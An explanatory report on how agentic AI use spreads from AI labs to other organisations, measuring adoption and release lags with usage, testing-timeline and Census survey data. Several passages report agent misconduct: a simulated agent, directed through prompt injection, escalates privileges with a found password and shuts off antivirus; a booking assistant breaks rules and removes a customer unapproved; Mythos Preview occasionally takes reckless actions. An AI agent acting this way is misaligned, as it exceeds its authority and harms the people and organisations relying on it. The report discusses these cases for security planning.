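# How advanced AI spreads from AI labs to other organisations, and the time this leaves for security work

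## What the adoption lag is and why it matters for security

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Labs also use these models themselves, earlier and more heavily than the organisations that buy from them. The adoption lag is the delay between the labs' use and their customers' use. In June 2026 almost every OpenAI employee used Codex, the company's tool for handing whole tasks to AI, compared with about one in six users at its business customers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures from OpenAI's usage data. In August 2025 the customers' share was barely above zero, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

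The delay matters for security because handing work to AI creates new problems, and the heaviest users tend to run into them first. If labs encounter one a year before banks and hospitals do, someone could in principle use that year to work on a fix.

### Deployers and agents

A deployer is an organisation that uses AI models in its work but does not train frontier models. *Don't just aim for frontier labs*, an essay by a security practitioner at a software company, gives the examples of a bank with an AI portfolio analyser, a hospital with AI assistance in triage and a utility that runs simulations with AI. The European Union's AI Act similarly distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The definitions do not match exactly, because a bank that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes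 a provider under the Act, even though it trains no frontier model and its security position is still that of a deployer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, uses the word more narrowly, for whoever serves an agent to users.

A chatbot answers questions, and a person then decides what to do with the answer. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, files and accounts. It might read a customer's complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and send the reply. Products do not always fit one type. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of the exchanges in Codex involved an external tool, as did 21.9% of those in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

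### Four dates and two lags

Four dates mark the way of a model from the lab into another organisation's daily work:

1. First internal use: a lab starts to use the model inside the company.
2. General release: the lab makes the model available to everyone.
3. Purchase: an organisation buys access.
4. Delegation: the organisation lets AI agents act in its own systems.

The release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its general release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues put the lag at roughly six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and they think it has shortened since. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release in 2025, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer.

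The lag for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is harder to measure. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026. In April it gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Giving a model to selected users before everyone else is called staged access. Anthropic declined to put the model on general sale because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a newer model for general use, with safeguards that block tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The lag is six weeks if measured to the partners' access in April, or more than three months if measured to the release of Fable 5, which is a different and more restricted model.

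Labs may hold future models back for longer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what labs would do with models that can carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains that labs have an incentive to keep such models internal, because a model that does the work of scarce and expensive researchers is worth more to its owner while competitors cannot use it.

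A lab's use of its own models is usually called internal deployment, but researchers disagree about what the term covers. Stix and colleagues limit it to systems that only the developing organisation can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects that this leaves out released models that do privileged work inside a lab, such as evaluating other models or maintaining training infrastructure. The broader definition fits the adoption lag better, because a lab can be far ahead of its customers in how it uses a product available to both.

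The use lag is the time between a lab reaching a given depth of use and deployers reaching the same depth. Depth of use means how much work an organisation hands to AI and how much access it gives AI to its systems. Suppose a lab first uses a model in January and has agents working in its own systems by February. It releases the model in March, a bank buys access in June, and the bank's agents start to act in its payment system the following February. The release lag is two months, from January to March, and the use lag for this bank is twelve months, from February to February.

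With Codex, the release lag explains little of the gap. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT remained the default tool for work inside OpenAI for the first few months after Codex went public, so the staff's deep use of Codex came after its release. Even so, the pattern of use at outside organisations in June 2026 looked much like that inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025, which puts the use lag on this measure between six months and a year. Johnston and colleagues infer that model capability cannot be the whole explanation, since groups with access to the same model use it so differently.

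Engineers across Anthropic used its coding agent, Claude Code, for months before it became a product, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison noted in July 2026 that new features still go to employees first, and that Anthropic ships only those that employees keep using. In this case, the lab's staff had access to the tool, and got into the habit of using it, before outside users did.

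### Why exposure follows depth of use

Business surveys often report an adoption rate, the share of organisations that use AI at all, by the survey's stated definition. This rate is a poor guide for security because buying access to AI changes little by itself. Wharton's *From Asking to Doing* observes that the organisations that get the most out of agents have rebuilt how they assign and review work. A company can hold licences for a long time before it does that.

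A chatbot that drafts letters can leak what staff type into it, or draft a bad letter that a person may not catch. An agent with a mailbox and a payment account can also send the letter and pay invoices.

Attackers can exploit that access through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads so that the system follows them. If the system is a chatbot without tools, the attacker can do little more than corrupt its answer. But cyber agencies from several allied countries, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, warn that a phishing message with hidden instructions could cause an agent that monitors email to download malware.

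Agents can also do damage without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

How far the damage spreads depends on what the agent can reach. Dan Lahav, co-founder of the security company Irregular, described a simulation in Sequoia Capital's *Securing the AI Frontier*, a podcast from late 2025. The agent's job was to summarise a company's files. An attacker who had got into the company's Slack chat told the agent to download a file, but its permissions and the antivirus program Windows Defender prevented this. The agent searched the files it could read and found a password in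 one of them. It used the password to gain wider privileges, until it could shut Defender down. Lahav stressed that this was a toy environment and did not expect many such attacks in the real world yet. Still, the attack started from permission to read files, which a company might grant to a summarising tool without much thought.

AI labs have given models more access than other organisations have, sometimes because a model proved reliable. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the technical document that accompanied the model, Anthropic found Mythos Preview so reliable that it gave the model more freedom to act and less human supervision than earlier models had. On rare occasions, the model then took reckless measures to complete a difficult task. Failures were rarer because the model was more reliable, but its wider access meant that each one could do more harm.

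By contrast, official advice from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its partners is to introduce agents step by step, limit them to low-risk tasks and strictly control privileges. An organisation that follows this advice deliberately lengthens its own use lag, which benefits security even if it reduces productivity.

### The argument for preparing early

Some security problems appear only when an organisation gives AI a lot of work and access. Labs do this first, so they run into these problems before deployers do. The delay gives people who have studied the problems at the labs time to develop protections, test them and get them to deployers.

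Lahav gave an early version of the argument in the same interview with Sequoia Capital. He said Irregular chose to work with labs before selling to ordinary companies so that it could see problems "six, twelve, twenty-four months ahead of time" and have solutions ready when "general deployers" need them. He was describing a business strategy to one of Irregular's backers and gave no measurements to support the figures, which are best read as the lag the strategy would need in order to work.

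Mythos Preview offers some support for the claim that labs meet problems first. Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use inside the company. No outside customer had the model yet, and Anthropic published an account of the behaviour when it announced the model in April. However, the review was designed to find such behaviour and missed it, which is a reason not to be too confident that labs will find problems early.

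The argument works only if the lag is long enough, labs and deployers have similar enough needs, and attackers do not arrive earlier.

The lag is long enough for a given protection only if the preparation window exceeds the lead time. The preparation window is the time between a security need becoming pressing at labs and becoming pressing at a stated share of deployers. The lead time is how long the protection takes from the start of research until deployers have it running. This may be weeks for a new permission setting and years for a new way of monitoring agents that talk to one another. The window can also close abruptly. Inside OpenAI, departments such as legal and recruiting went from light to predominant use of Codex within about a month.

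A long adoption lag does little for security if nobody outside the lab knows what happened there. Delaney and colleagues point out that models used only inside a lab receive little outside scrutiny, and that some may never be released. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand and react to the technology. A long release lag can therefore leave deployers worse prepared if the lab keeps its experience to itself and then releases a much stronger model in one step. A long use lag after release is safer in this respect, because outside researchers can study the product while most organisations are still using it lightly.

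People who work at deployers doubt the similarity between labs and other organisations more than any other condition. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* holds that failures such as an attacker redirecting an agent's goal, or an agent misusing its tools and privileges, arise only when a model runs in an application with real data and real permissions, and that labs cannot reliably simulate the variety of these settings. This is a strong objection to the idea that a lab could finish security work before a product ships. It is a weaker objection to the argument from the adoption lag, because labs are also workplaces, with mailboxes, code repositories and staff who grant agents too much access. What they learn there should carry over fairly well to a software company, but less well to a hospital with twenty-year-old record systems. Labs also have to protect model weights (the numerical parameters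 that make up a trained model) from theft, which hospitals do not.

Unlike the other two conditions, the one about attackers doesn't depend on whether the victim uses AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre reports that criminals already use AI to develop attacks faster and launch them at scale. A company that has never bought an AI tool can still be a target, so slow adoption doesn't protect it. An analysis in Lawfare argues that staged access can help by giving defenders time to find flaws and distribute fixes before attackers have the same capability. That time may be short, because restricted frontier AI often becomes free, open-source AI before long, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*.

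The argument joins two fields that have had little contact. AI security researchers, such as Stix and colleagues, study what can go wrong with powerful models and concentrate on the labs. Economists of technology diffusion study why organisations take so long to make full use of an invention, and mostly treat the delay as a loss. Their standard example is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in 1990. Many owners first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The large gains came when they rebuilt production around small motors, a change that took decades to spread. Johnston and colleagues, who place their findings in this tradition, caution that AI may spread faster, because a company can try new ways of working with agents without rebuilding a factory.

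## How far AI companies are ahead in using their own models

The most detailed measurement of the gap between a lab and its customers is the Codex study by Johnston and colleagues. Four of the six researchers work at OpenAI, and the company paid the other two, both professors, as contractors. These ties gave them access to usage records that outsiders could not have got. They compared people with personal accounts, people whose employers pay for a Business or Enterprise plan, and OpenAI's own workers. Automated classifiers sorted the requests by type of task, so the researchers did not have to read anyone's messages.

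People in all three groups can use ChatGPT or Codex, so the paper tracks how far each group had moved from the chatbot to the agent. It counts both users and output tokens, the small units of text that a model writes. Codex's token share is its percentage of the two products' combined output tokens.

| June 2026 | OpenAI workers | Organisational users | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | almost all | 17.3% | fewer than 1% |
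| Codex's share of output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used a skill (saved instructions for a recurring task) that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

A minority of heavy users produce most of the tokens at customer organisations, which makes customers look fairly close to OpenAI when measured by token share. Codex accounts for 88.3% of all the tokens that engineers at these organisations generate, but for the average engineer the share is only 26.8%, because that average counts every engineer equally. A company may therefore have a few engineers who run agents all day and many colleagues who have never opened Codex. Its first security problems with agents are likely to come from those few engineers, well before agents are common across the company.

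The groups also differ in how they use Codex. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents working at once at some point. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as simultaneous only if they worked in separate threads and overlapped for at least 30 seconds. On 11 June, the median OpenAI user had agents running for 2.5 hours. Users at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents running nonstop. Nobody can read everything three agents do at that rate, so these employees have to supervise by sampling, reviewing results or using other software. Most customers did not yet have this problem in June 2026.

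### Reading a time lag from two curves

The table describes a single month, so it can't show how many months customers are behind the lab. Measuring that lag requires Codex's token share over time for both groups. If the two shares are plotted against time, the vertical distance between the curves is the gap on a given day, and the horizontal distance is the lag, meaning the number of months between the dates on which the lab and its customers reach the same share.

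The average engineer at a customer organisation was at 26.8% in June 2026. OpenAI reports that its average worker was below 10% through August 2025 and that its average engineer had passed 50% by December. OpenAI's engineers therefore probably passed 27% in the autumn of 2025, six to nine months before engineers at customer organisations. The lag could be somewhat longer, because the figure for OpenAI's engineers rose earlier than the rest of the company's and may already have been well above the company average in August.

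This fits the lag of six to twelve months implied by Johnston and colleagues' broader comparison with OpenAI in the second half of 2025, when OpenAI's engineers already used agents for most of their AI work but other departments lagged behind. That period began a little under twelve months before the study's cut-off date of 11 June and ended a little under six months before it, so the width of the range reflects the length of the period chosen, not a statistical margin of error.

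All these figures are backward lags, which measure how long ago the lab was where deployers are now. Planning security work also requires the forward lag, which is how long deployers will take to reach the lab's present level. Let L(t) be the lab's level at time t, D(t) the deployers' level and T today. The backward lag b solves L(T − b) = D(T), and the forward lag f solves D(T + f) = L(T). Existing data can be used to estimate b, but finding f requires a forecast of the deployers' level after today.

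The backward and forward lags are equal if deployers follow the lab's path with a constant delay, but they can differ widely if deployers move faster or slower than the lab did. Suppose a lab's share rises by 10 percentage points a month from month 0, and deployers' share rises by 5 points a month from month 4. In month 10, the lab is at 100% and deployers are at 30%. The lab was at 30% in month 3, so the backward lag is seven months. Deployers will reach 100% in month 24, so the forward lag is fourteen months.

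Another weakness of token share as a measure of the forward lag is that it cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's curve has been almost flat since reaching that limit, although its staff keep giving more work to AI. The median OpenAI researcher generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. By the time customers match OpenAI's June 2026 token share, OpenAI will probably have moved further ahead in ways that token share cannot capture.

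Which lag to use depends on the security problem. Some problems may arise once engineers hand a quarter of their AI work to agents. OpenAI would have met these around autumn 2025, and the average customer had reached the same level of use by June 2026, so no time was left to prepare for them. Other problems may arise only when one person runs five agents at once. Most customers still had the whole forward lag to prepare for those.

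### Lawyers as a worked example

Lawyers started using Codex later than engineers, but those at OpenAI adopted it much faster than those at customer organisations. In January 2026, Codex accounted for almost none of the tokens used in OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments. Its share rose gradually to about 20% by early April, then jumped to about 75% within a month. Among legal users at customer organisations, the average share was 1.9% in June.

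OpenAI's lawyers were near that level in January, so the backward lag is about five months. If the customers' lawyers followed the same path five months later, they would reach 20% in early September 2026 and 75% in early October. These dates are likely to be off by a few weeks either way, because "close to zero" in January is an imprecise starting point.

Both dates have passed, but OpenAI's later publications do not show whether the jump happened. *Enterprise signals* reports that weekly Codex users in customers' legal departments had grown 108-fold since February, compared with fivefold growth in engineering. A token share cannot be worked out from this growth in users without the starting number. If one lawyer in 2,000 used Codex in February, 108-fold growth would bring that to only about one in twenty. *From assistance to execution* (2026), which announced the same data in August, puts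 Codex's token share among enterprise customers at 64% in June. This agrees with the earlier study's 63.3%, but both figures are for June, so it adds no later data point.

Customers may take longer than OpenAI did, because the jump in OpenAI's legal department came during a company-wide effort to adopt Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback. Few customers will have made a comparable effort. On the other hand, customers' lawyers started with better models and a more mature product than OpenAI's lawyers had in January. Individual users, who get no company training, also took on larger tasks quickly. An AI classifier estimated that the share who sent at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Still, early October is better treated as the earliest plausible date than as a forecast.

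The gap between the heaviest users and typical ones is also growing among OpenAI's enterprise customers. OpenAI found that in January, the top tenth of these customers, ranked by tokens per active user, generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as those in the middle. By June, they generated 8.3 times as many. Because the average includes the heaviest adopters, the forward lag of a typical company may be considerably longer than that of the average user. OpenAI's own staff are even further ahead, as 95% of them use plugins every week, compared with 21% of users in the top group.

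### How far to trust the OpenAI figures

OpenAI sells Codex, so it gains if customers conclude that they are behind and should use Codex more. Its staff also reviewed the paper before publication. Neither is a reason to reject the figures, which come from usage logs rather than a survey, but outsiders cannot check them.

OpenAI is an unusually easy place to use agents. Johnston and colleagues point out that its workers face no limits on how much AI they use, know the models well and share tips with one another. OpenAI's experience therefore shows how quickly people can adopt agents when they face almost no obstacles. An organisation with a fixed AI budget and an approval process for new software will probably take at least as long.

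The study covers only one vendor, OpenAI, so a company whose engineers use Anthropic's Claude Code and whose other staff use ChatGPT appears in it as a light user of agents. The study also counts work that ChatGPT does with tools as chatbot use. Both effects make customers look further behind than they are. However, the sample makes the lag look shorter, because everyone in the organisational group has an employer that already pays OpenAI. Organisations that have bought no AI are missing from the data, and their lag must be longer. Six to twelve months is therefore a reasonable estimate for organisations that already pay for AI, but too short for the economy as a whole.

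### Anthropic's code

A second lab, Anthropic, reports a similar change in its own work. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025.

Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines that went into production. The system that attributes code to Claude also misses some of it, and other software generated some of the remaining lines automatically, so humans typed less than a fifth of the production code.

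In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. When it polled 130 members of its research teams in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company believes the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

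At both Anthropic and OpenAI, agents took over most of the engineers' work with AI in little more than a year. At Anthropic, the share of finished code written by AI rose from a few percent to more than 80% in about fifteen months. OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025, and eleven months later the average engineer there used it for more than 90% of their AI output. The measures differ, since OpenAI's counts everything the models write and not only finished code.

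Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Other heavy users can expect the same problem. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website.

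Anthropic gives no matching figure for its customers, so their lag behind the company cannot be measured directly. The nearest evidence is a footnote about GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed. Developers there made about one billion commits, or saved changes to code, in 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, about fourteen times the previous year's rate. Growth on this scale is hard to explain unless many programmers outside the labs also use agents heavily, although the count does not separate human from AI work and may include the labs' own projects. The lag may therefore be shorter in software development than in other kinds of work.

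### Release lags of recent models

Part of any lead could come from the delay between a lab's staff first using a model and its public release, but labs rarely publish the date of first use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview does give it. For most other models, the best public substitute is the date outside safety testers got access. The blogger miclchen, with research help from Claude, collected these dates from the labs' and testers' own reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

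| Model | Earliest known access | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff, 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to partners only | 6 weeks |
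| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, 2 April 2026 | April 2026 | 1 to 4 weeks |

METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio are independent organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The dates when they received models give only a rough minimum for the release lag. A lab's staff may have had the model for weeks before the testers did, and the testers may have received an earlier version than the one the lab later sold. The known gaps for ordinary releases in 2025 and early 2026 range from one to four weeks. Even if the true lags were twice as long, they would account for only a small part of a use lag of six to twelve months.

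Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept off general sale, broke this pattern. Its restricted successor, Fable 5, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted defenders of important software. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model or speed up frontier AI development. Anthropic's apps send these requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 went on sale, the release lag ended for a hospital that wants scheduling help, but a security company that wants to test its defences with the model's full abilities may still be waiting.

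Anthropic says it used Fable 5 extensively in-house before releasing it but doesn't say when that use began, so the length of the release lag is unknown. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the system card. Anthropic said it was working to restore access.

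GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it first to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, so that businesses could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The selected organisations had a head start of days, compared with about two months for Anthropic's partners between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. OpenAI says the model had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it. The company's safety overview does not give a date for this, so the full release lag is again unknown.

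### Reasons for longer or shorter release lags

The essay *Model access for third-parties*, from the summer of 2026, estimates that public models will probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. The author doesn't derive the figure from data, and it is well above the gaps of 2025. The author expects longer lags mainly because governments will have more say over releases and tend to move slowly. More capable models also need more testing and stronger safeguards. The labs' need for revenue and the use of AI to speed up testing push towards shorter lags, but the author expects the causes of delay to outweigh them. The author also sees perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models are the last generation to go on general sale.

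Proper outside testing would lengthen some lags. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. A lab that gave every outside tester that long would have a release lag of at least four weeks. As miclchen records, Apollo Research got Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed much more time to develop the experiments.

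Researchers also tend to expect longer delays, at least for models that can help build better AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. The most common reason, raised in 12 interviews, was that a lab would not want to help its competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned limited computing power, which a lab can either rent to customers or use for its own research. One of them suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries.

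The strongest counter-argument, made in ten interviews, was that labs depend on revenue and investors and so cannot hold models back for long. A startup founder thought that researchers underrate this pressure, because labs need to raise perhaps $20 billion a year and must show growth to get it. Another possibility is that labs keep their strongest model and sell smaller ones trained to imitate it. Customers would then get regular releases while the gap between their models and the lab's best one grew. The interviews took place before Mythos Preview existed, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so the results are more useful for identifying possible motives than for measuring how many researchers hold each view.

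The delay before labs release a model can matter more over time even if its length stays the same. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with rough numbers based on a forecasting model by AI Futures. At an early stage, the best internal AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and the three-month-older model that outsiders use makes it about twice as fast, so insiders work about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders. At a later stage, the speedups are 84 times and 9 times, so the same delay lets insiders work about nine times as fast as outsiders. The author expects these numbers to overstate the gap, because many outsiders do work that AI speeds up less than software research. The growth in the gap depends on progress continuing to accelerate. If it does, people who develop protections outside the labs would fall further behind even if labs released every model as promptly as before.

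## How many businesses use AI and how fast the share grows

The Codex data cover only organisations that already pay OpenAI, but the US Census Bureau also counts businesses that use no AI. In its survey of early November 2026, 25.0% of US businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026), up from about 17% a year earlier. Other measures go as high as 89%, mostly because they surveyed different groups and defined use differently.

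### How the Census Bureau counts

The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes the design of the survey, known as the BTOS. Every year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. It sends the questionnaire to a different panel every two weeks, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks. The sample covers most employers, small and large, but leaves out farms, railways, religious organisations and public administration, so the survey does not measure how many government agencies use AI.

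Answering the survey is voluntary, and about one business in ten does so. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the Bureau received about 20,000 answers per round in late 2025. The Bureau weights the answers to make up for differences in response rates between states, sectors and size groups. Weighting can't correct the result if businesses that use AI are more or less willing to answer than similar businesses that don't use it.

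If 20,000 answers came from a simple random sample, a share near 20% would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The real series varies more. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the results, shows that the share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two rounds in early 2026 and then began to climb again. An average of six consecutive rounds is more reliable because it includes every panel once.

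Each business counts equally in the headline figure, whatever its size. Since 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, the figure mostly describes very small firms.

### Two changes of wording

Until the autumn of 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, according to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024). By late 2025 it had reached about 10%, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

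That wording missed many users. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's account of interviews with respondents. Some thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no, then mentioned using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

On 17 November 2025, the Bureau began to ask whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions". The measured share almost doubled, to about 18% at the end of the year. Allen found that the increase varied widely by industry, with the rate rising by 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services. This makes sense because a factory that used AI only in its accounts department could correctly have answered no to the old question.

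Nobody can join the two series, because nobody knows how businesses would have answered the new question in 2023. Ramp reports that one Census economist opposed the change for this reason. Growth within each series is still informative. The share rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025 under the old wording, and by 7.7 points in just under a year under the broader wording.

The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining in brackets that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traced the change to Executive Order 14434. The Bureau also replaced its list of examples, which had general terms such as machine learning and voice recognition. The new list includes generative tools for marketing or coding and virtual agents for customer service.

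The new wording has had no obvious effect on the national figure so far. The figure was 24.6% in the last round with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The share in health care and social assistance dropped from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it had fallen by just as much in February, when the wording stayed the same. Two rounds are too few to rule out a small effect. Goldman Sachs, whose tracker Lichtenberg summarises, put the latest rise at 0.4 points, which matches the rise from 24.6%, the last figure before the change, to 25.0%.

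### The path since November 2025

The share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It then grew faster. The six-round average, calculated from Kent Applied's table, was 17.9% for November to January, 19.2% for February to early May, and 23.3% for mid-July to early October. That is growth of about 0.4 percentage points a month up to the spring and about 0.8 points a month afterwards.

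The Bureau switched to a new sample at the end of July, which could have produced part of the rise. The new sample is unlikely to be the main cause, because the share rose only from 21.5% to 21.8% at the switch, and growth had already sped up in May and June.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than smaller ones. The table combines Willison's six-round averages from the October 2026 release with Allen's figures on the make-up of the US economy.

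| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of US employment | Share of firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 21.1% to 23.8%, depending on size |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of all firms but employ more than half of the workforce. Weighting each size group by employment, instead of counting every firm equally, raises the share using AI from about a quarter to about 34%. This is probably still a little low, because the largest employers are in the same group as firms with 250 staff.

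The gap between the largest firms and the rest has also widened. The share of the largest firms using AI was about 30% in February 2026, so it rose by roughly ten points in eight months. Among firms with fewer than 20 employees, the Census Bureau found no significant change between December and May. Lichtenberg reports that more than half of the largest firms expect to be using AI within six months, while growth has slowed among firms with fewer than ten employees.

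A change over a month or two is weak evidence of a trend. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI use declining at large companies. In Willison's version of that chart, the share fell from a peak of around 14% in July to about 12% in August. The Bureau changed the question that November, so nobody can tell whether the decline would have lasted. The ten-point rise at large firms in 2026 can't be compared with the earlier figures because it comes from answers to the new, broader question.

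AI use differs as much between industries as between size groups. In the round that ended on 3 May 2026, the share was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. By December, the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Use can also vary widely within a broad sector. Within health care and social assistance, Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. A plan to protect "health care" would therefore cover two groups at quite different stages of adoption.

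### Why other measures are higher

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives October results from Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software and can see whether its customers pay for AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives in four countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Allen's note adds two US sources, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives, and the Real-Time Population Survey, in which individuals describe their own use of AI.

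| Measure | Who is included | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | US employer businesses, each counted equally | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0%, November 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey (Allen) | US workers | Use of generative AI at work | 41%, November 2025 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Allen) | US firms, weighted by employment | Use of large language models | 54%, November 2025 |
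| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Allen) | US firms, weighted by employment | Use of any AI | 78%, November 2025 |
| Ramp AI Index (Kharazian) | US businesses that use Ramp | Any payment for AI during the month | 56.8%, October 2026 |
| *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues) | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Current use of AI | 69%, November 2025 to January 2026 |
| McKinsey survey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | 89%, May to June 2026 |

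#### Payments

Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses. All of them chose a fairly new kind of finance software, so they may be quicker than others to buy new technology in general. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the September figure, 55.9%, as more than half of "all businesses", but the figure covers only Ramp's customers.

Payments are also an imperfect measure of use. The St. Louis Fed points out that the index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. But Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that a company can pay for a subscription its staff rarely open. Many payments are small. The median firm in Kharazian's data spends $16.32 per employee a month on AI, compared with a median of $10,200 among the top 1% of firms.

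Ramp and the Census Bureau differ much more on the level of AI adoption than on its speed. In December 2025, Ramp had 87 customers that paid for AI for every 100 that did not. By October 2026, it had 131. In the Census Bureau's BTOS, the number of businesses that used AI for every 100 that did not rose from 22 to 33 over roughly the same months. Both ratios grew by about half. Ramp's customers seem to be further along a similar path, so their current adoption may be an early indication of what other businesses will do later.

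#### Executives' answers

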